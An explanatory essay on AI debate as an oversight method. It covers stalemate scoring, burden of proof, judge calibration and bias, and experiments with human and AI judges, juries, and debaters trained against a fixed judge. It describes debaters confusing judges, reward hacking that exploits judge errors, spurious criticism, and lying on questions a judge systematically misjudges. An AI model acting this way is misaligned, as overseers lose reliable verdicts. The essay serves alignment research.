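| Default verdict | Alice gets | Bob gets | Who gains from the stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender of the status quo wins | 1 | 0 | Alice, by 0.7 |
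| The challenger wins | 0 | 1 | Bob, by 0.3 |
| Each gets the judge's probability, here 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Alice, by 0.2 |
| Both get nothing | 0 | 0 | Neither |

If **the defender wins** by default, Alice gains from confusing the judge even when her case is good. If she has a 90% chance of winning an orderly debate, she can raise it to 100% by making sure the debate never reaches a conclusion. Training would teach the system to complicate any dispute in which it defends an existing arrangement. It might keep adding considerations, such as winter staffing and the software contract, without saying which of them matter.

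If the challenger, Bob, wins by default, he gains by keeping the judge undecided. A system trained this way would learn to raise vague doubts about whatever is already in place. When one model plays both sides, it can learn to be clear on one side and obscure on the other.

If **the reward follows the judge's probability**, only a debater who expects to end up below 50% gains from a stalemate. If Alice has a 90% chance of winning, confusing the judge would reduce her expected reward from 0.9 to 0.5. This seems much better than the other three defaults, because it gives the stronger side a reason to avoid confusing the judge. The weaker side still has a reason to do so, and a dishonest debater facing a capable opponent will usually be the weaker side.

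If both debaters score 0 when the judge does not settle, they have a reason to avoid stalemates, but the game is no longer zero-sum. Their scores add up to 1 if the judge settles and 0 otherwise, so both gain from making the judge feel sure, whether or not the evidence supports it.

The scoring formula can also give debaters a reason to prefer a stalemate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* uses logarithmic scoring, under which each debater scores −1 if the judge ends at 50%. If the judge ends at 90% for one side, the winner scores about −0.15 and the loser −3.32. Given a choice between a certain stalemate and a debate that will end at 90% or 10%, a debater should prefer the stalemate unless its chance of winning is above 73%. Two evenly matched debaters would therefore both prefer to leave the judge at 50%. There is no sign that the human debaters exploited this, but an AI system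 trained on thousands of debates might. Rewarding each debater with the probability the judge assigns to its side avoids the problem, since the two rewards always add up to 1. The vote-based rewards of Kenton and colleagues work in much the same way, and an evenly split judge gives each side 0.5.

Debates need a similar rule for claims that the debaters themselves are unsure of. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They instead score the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.03 bits when the claim is true, and the honest one gains about 7.6 bits when it is false. On average, the honest debater comes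 out ahead by about 0.12 bits per claim.

### The burden of proof

Courts have long needed rules for disputes that nobody can resolve. In a civil case, the person who brings the claim usually has the burden of proof, and the court dismisses the claim if they don't meet it. In a criminal case, the prosecution has the burden and the court presumes the defendant is innocent. Outside the courts, people tend to expect proof from whoever wants to change things.

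A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't make either side's claim more likely to be true. An earlier example assumed that the hospital had to be at least 85% sure before it switched to the software. That threshold is reasonable if wrongly switching would be about 5.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping the nurses, since 0.85/0.15 is about 5.7. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold should be 50%.

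The burden can also be impossible to meet, which lawyers call a devil's proof. For example, the owner of a patent on a manufacturing process may have no way to find out which process a rival used. One remedy is to reverse the burden, so that the rival has to show it used a different process. In debate, requiring Alice to prove that no possible argument could settle the question would be a devil's proof. The board game avoids this because Bob has to produce one quick win instead.

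Debate protocols also assign burdens of proof, often without using the term. In the 2019 trials, Barnes and colleagues treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes saw the problem with this rule while playing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. The honest case was that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw, so the bad argument counted as correct under the rule.

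Kenton and colleagues placed the burden of proof on Alice, the debater who proposes the solution. They told the judge that she could use standard undergraduate facts without proof, but that her solution was incorrect if it relied on an advanced result she hadn't fully proved. This rule guards against invented theorems, but Alice can lose with a right answer if she relies on a real theorem without fully proving it. Likewise, a debater with a right answer can lose under a rule that rejects overly sensitive arguments.

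The hospital's burden of proof should not be the rule for rewarding debaters. The hospital has to act even when the judge is undecided, and if the judge is at 60% for the software, it can sensibly keep its nurses. But if Alice, who argued against the software, also receives the full reward, she learns that leaving the judge at 60% for her opponent is as good as winning the argument. The developers could give Alice 0.4 and Bob 0.6 while the hospital keeps its nurses. Heckett and Conitzer similarly model debate with one person choosing the rule for picking a winner and the debaters responding strategically to it.

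### What would the judge's uncertainty have to mean?

Rewarding debaters according to the judge's probability relies heavily on that number. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on some questions, the best strategies on both sides may produce arguments too complex for the judge, and the debate ends in stalemate. They hope the judge will then report being unsure, so that debate at least doesn't leave anyone confident in a wrong answer. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* likewise describes the goal as a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

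This hope depends on the judge being calibrated on the unresolved debates taken separately, not just on average across all debates, and staying calibrated as the debaters get better at being confusing. Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence in each of 100 debates. In 80 of them, the debaters settled the question and the judge is always right. The other 20 were stalemates that the judge failed to recognise, and the judge is right in half of them. The judge is right in 90 of the 100 debates, and so is perfectly calibrated on average, but nobody could identify the stalemates from the reported confidence.

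A judge can also be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who always reports 50% confidence in two randomly ordered answers is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the correct one. Across all the turns in the New York experiment, judges were best calibrated in the debates between copies of GPT-4, which Michael and colleagues attribute to the many times those judges reported a confidence between 50% and 60%. In the human debates, judges were overconfident near the top of the scale, where an unnoticed stalemate would do the most harm.

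Even an honest 50% is ambiguous. The judge may have found the evidence evenly balanced, in which case more debate probably won't help. The judge may have seen that the decisive evidence was missing, in which case someone should collect it. Or the judge may have lost track of the argument, in which case the debaters should try again with a simpler one. Asking the judge to choose between these explanations would take little effort.

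AI judges need an explicit option to remain undecided. Radharapu and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-4o often picked a side on contentious questions unless the prompt offered a neutral answer. They therefore allowed ties everywhere, but whether a debate ended in one depended mainly on which model was judging. When judges instead scored each side separately from 0 to 10, they often gave equal scores because both cases were well written, so these ties are better evidence about the writing than about the question. The researchers also caution that disagreement doesn't always call for neutrality. For example, countries have different laws on alcohol, and a developer may want a model to give the answer that applies locally.

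Abstentions may be more informative when the judge has a narrower reason to abstain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI judges that graded text against specific criteria and could reply that they were unable to assess one. Each language model abstained mostly on one set of dialogues, nearly always when grading how well the speaker recovered from errors. Perhaps those dialogues contained no error to recover from. The language models also abstained mostly on items where a different type of judge had abstained. The study tested grading rather than debate, but this agreement suggests that "I can't assess this" can reflect the material more than the judge's own tendency to abstain.

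A debate can also record an open question for later debates. In the system described in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the adjudicator can return "unresolved", and the AI agent must then add the point to a list of things it doesn't know. Opponents can see the list and question the agent about it. When the agent later revises its position, it must either resolve each item with new evidence or argument, or leave it open and accept a weaker position. In the triage dispute, Alice would have to list "we don't know whether volunteer hospitals are typical", and Bob could open her next debate by questioning her about it.

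## Can a judge be settled and still be wrong?

A judge who ignores the debate is settled from the first statement, because nothing the debaters add will change the verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. A default verdict can deal with a judge who remains undecided, but a judge who has settled on the wrong answer is harder to notice because the debate looks finished.

The stopping rule doesn't reveal whether a settled judge is wrong. If Bob has the right answer but almost no chance of changing this judge's mind, even a small penalty for speaking gives him a reason to resign. His resignation correctly signals that the judge has settled, and Alice receives the reward for a false answer.

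### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Consider the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, but it sounds fine because roses are flowers. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" makes the flaw obvious. A debate judge with this bias may accept a poor argument for a familiar answer and reject a good one for an unfamiliar answer.

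In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that some judges might hold false beliefs that no argument could change. An honest debater would then lose, and training would teach the system to repeat what people already think. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors, meaning errors that recur in the same direction.

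### People who began with a false belief

Carro and colleagues ran an experiment with 507 people, published in October 2026, to test how well debate corrects false beliefs. They chose ten technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each.

Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will find the false statement more plausible.

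In the main condition, 92 people read a debate on the specific statements and then chose again. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of up to 100 words and had no information about what the judge believed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

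More people had the right answer after the debate, because 19 switched to it and four switched to the wrong one. But 35 of the 54 people who had started with the wrong answer kept it. The results also depended on people's general beliefs.

| General belief at the start | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 66 |
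| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 70 |

People with a false general belief improved more than the others and were slightly more confident, but most still chose the wrong answer. A debater who met only judges like these would win more often by defending the false statement. However, 44.4% of the 45 people chose the right answer, which is too close to half in a group this small to be sure of this.

The 16-point improvement is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read similar debates before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about ten points. The main group had more room to improve because it happened to start well below chance.

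High confidence after a debate was a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that 28% of judgments had a confidence of at least 85, and a quarter of those were wrong.

Because every debate stopped after three rounds, we don't know whether the 35 people who kept the wrong answer had settled on it. A fourth round might have changed their minds. Researchers could find out by continuing the debate with such people until the honest debater has nothing left to say.

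It is also unclear whether debate corrected the underlying belief or only the answer. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answer a question about another statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. No domain experts had checked the statements, and the questions were simple factual ones, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a long chain of reasoning.

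### Voting favours the side that is already ahead

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues examined this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their votes afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Individual accuracy in these groups rose by 13 points, and combining votes increased the gain to 19 points.

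Voting can also make matters worse. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of three judges is right 65% of the time. When each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time, and with seven judges this falls to 37%. Similarly, in the experiment, weighted votes after the debate were right in 86.1% of the groups where most people had begun with the true general belief, but in only 44.4% of the others.

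Discussion helped less than voting. The 127 people mentioned above talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges and lone dissenters

The same study collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

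These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate slightly reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Resistance to changing an answer may therefore partly reflect how a model weighed these two instructions.

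The researchers then had panels of AI judges discuss the debate before each judge gave a final answer. In panels consisting only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Mixing different models and personas reversed this pattern.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
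|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform three-judge panels, correct minority judges were on average more confident than incorrect ones, so low confidence doesn't explain why the correct judges gave way. Requiring those panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, so a panel may be unanimous only because its correct member gave in. By contrast, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This reversal from loss to gain was statistically clear only with seven judges, and because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, we can't tell which mattered.

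### Beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is the closest earlier study. It recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, most of whom judged several claims. The judges could question the debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, over three rounds.

Mainstream judges and sceptics gained almost exactly the same amount of accuracy from debate, relative to their own starting points. The study's summary makes debate look much less helpful to sceptics, with an improvement of 4.7 points against 15.2 for mainstream judges, because those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy.

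| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The mainstream judges showed a larger difference because they did so badly with a single adviser. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. The sceptics were right about 60% of the time before hearing any arguments, so their general outlook had not given them false beliefs about most of the specific claims.

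Debate corrected mistakes less often when judges were confident in them. Judges who were wrong and had little confidence in their answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of such confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. Debate had a clearer advantage in protecting judges who were already right. Among those who began at least 70% confident in the right answer, 13.1% abandoned it after debate and 26.7% after consultancy.

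Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and what turned out to be true, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). But 0.231 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50%.

### What happens when debaters train against a judge

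So far the debaters had not trained against these judges. Training gives them thousands of chances to learn which claims a judge wrongly accepts. Kenton and colleagues studied this in August 2026, using a smaller AI model as the judge and keeping it unchanged throughout. They trained a stronger model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when the judge accepted its solutions. They used the correct answers only for their own measurements.

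Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions eventually fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking. The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checks became more superficial. A developer who saw only the verdicts would have thought training was going well.

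The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The model's best accuracy on problems held back from training was also somewhat higher.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding the judge's approval and rewarding correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

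Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but after training it was almost as accurate as usual. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberately wrong answer. This is a mild test, since the dishonesty came from a prompt and not from the model's training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was its only task. When its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

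The main result depended on the critic's word limit. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models and protocols will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The study covers only mathematics, where every answer is clearly right or wrong, so it is weak evidence about disputes over values or ambiguous evidence.

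They contrast their result with a concurrent project that trained a proposer and a critic on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and reward hacking got worse. Accuracy can improve despite this because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. If a judge rejects 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, most of its verdicts on right solutions are mistaken, but a right solution still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The proposer can therefore learn from the judge even though its individual verdicts are unreliable.

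In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues examined whether debate would give a weak judge better labels to use as rewards, though they did not train any debaters. They scored verdicts on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles using macro-F1, which counts performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so that a judge could not do well just by approving everything when most solutions are right.

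Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in the three pairings of debater and judge where it beat consultancy. In the other two, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. This improvement is useful for training because accepting a wrong solution reinforces the model's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

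Debate failed where judges relied on a critic no better than themselves. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first test whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These conditions are based on five pairings, so they are only a reasonable hypothesis. Even if both hold, the judge might do worse after the debaters have trained against it.

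### Would a jury make fewer mistakes?

A judge's average accuracy can be misleading when a debater chooses which claims the judge sees. Suppose a judge gets only 1% of small claims wrong. If a dishonest debater can break down its case in 200 ways, each ending in a different claim, there is an 87% chance that at least one ends in a claim this judge gets wrong. The debater would still have to know which one, but training rewards it for learning that. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation concentrates the mistakes in AI-generated research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

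According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries may reduce the risk. The reasoning is that a false claim that exploits one person's blind spot might not fool someone with a different background. The paper also warns that a jury whose members share a bias would preserve it.

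*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much a larger jury helps. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

If judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and five judges cut the variance by 80% compared with one. If ρ is 0.8, five judges cut it by only 16%, and adding more can't cut it by more than 20%. In the experiments, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The strongest models made mostly the same mistakes, so combining their votes improved accuracy very little.

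Diversity therefore matters more than the number of judges. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from seven AI judges instead of three, but they did not test voting in mixed panels, which may be the most promising design. Their experiment also used debaters with assigned statements. A much harder test would be to train the debaters against the jury and check whether they find errors that all its members share.

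There is less evidence on whether better instructions to judges would help. Telling judges to check each criticism for themselves is an obvious remedy for the failure that Elasky and colleagues found, but it needs testing. An AI judge may at least follow its instructions for longer than a debater does. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training overrode the instruction that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the judge received no such training. Simply telling human judges to ignore their prior beliefs probably would not be enough.

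### What a safety case requires of human judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one sketched by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers AI agents that do AI research inside a company, and excludes questions that involve value judgments. Most of the training verdicts would come from a model that simulates human judges, so the argument needs a limit on two systematic errors: the gap between human judgments and the truth, and the gap between the simulation and human judgments.

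UK AISI is less concerned about random errors, which it expects to average out over training. Two judges who are both right 80% of the time would look the same on a measure of average accuracy, but they can reward different strategies. The first has a 20% chance of error on every question, so a debater who lies against an honest opponent wins only 20% of the time, and honesty is always the better strategy. The second is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A debater who learns to recognise the questions this judge gets wrong does best by lying on those and telling the truth on the others.

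UK AISI suggests using trial debates to show that human error is small enough. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but good performance there may not carry over to other subjects. Elsewhere, they can check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases, but they may miss biases that nobody has identified. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. The institute expects that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

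A judge's decision can go wrong in many ways. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with contested values, limited attention, limited expertise and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. More time or a clearer debate might help a judge whose attention is limited, but would do much less to correct a false belief that the judge has no reason to doubt.

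The sketch includes an extra check on finished research papers. A version of the system trained for checking would debate each paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But if it passes because of an error that the simulated judge makes every time, it will pass all three.

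UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers how to strengthen the debate protocol to partly make up for such errors. One idea is to let debaters block questions they expect people to get systematically wrong. Bob could then say that the judge is likely to misjudge a claim, and the debate would have to settle it some other way. This would use what debaters learn about judges during training, but a losing debater would also have a reason to block every claim that might expose it. The rules would need to limit objections or require evidence of the bias, such as how similar judges had done on comparable questions with known answers.
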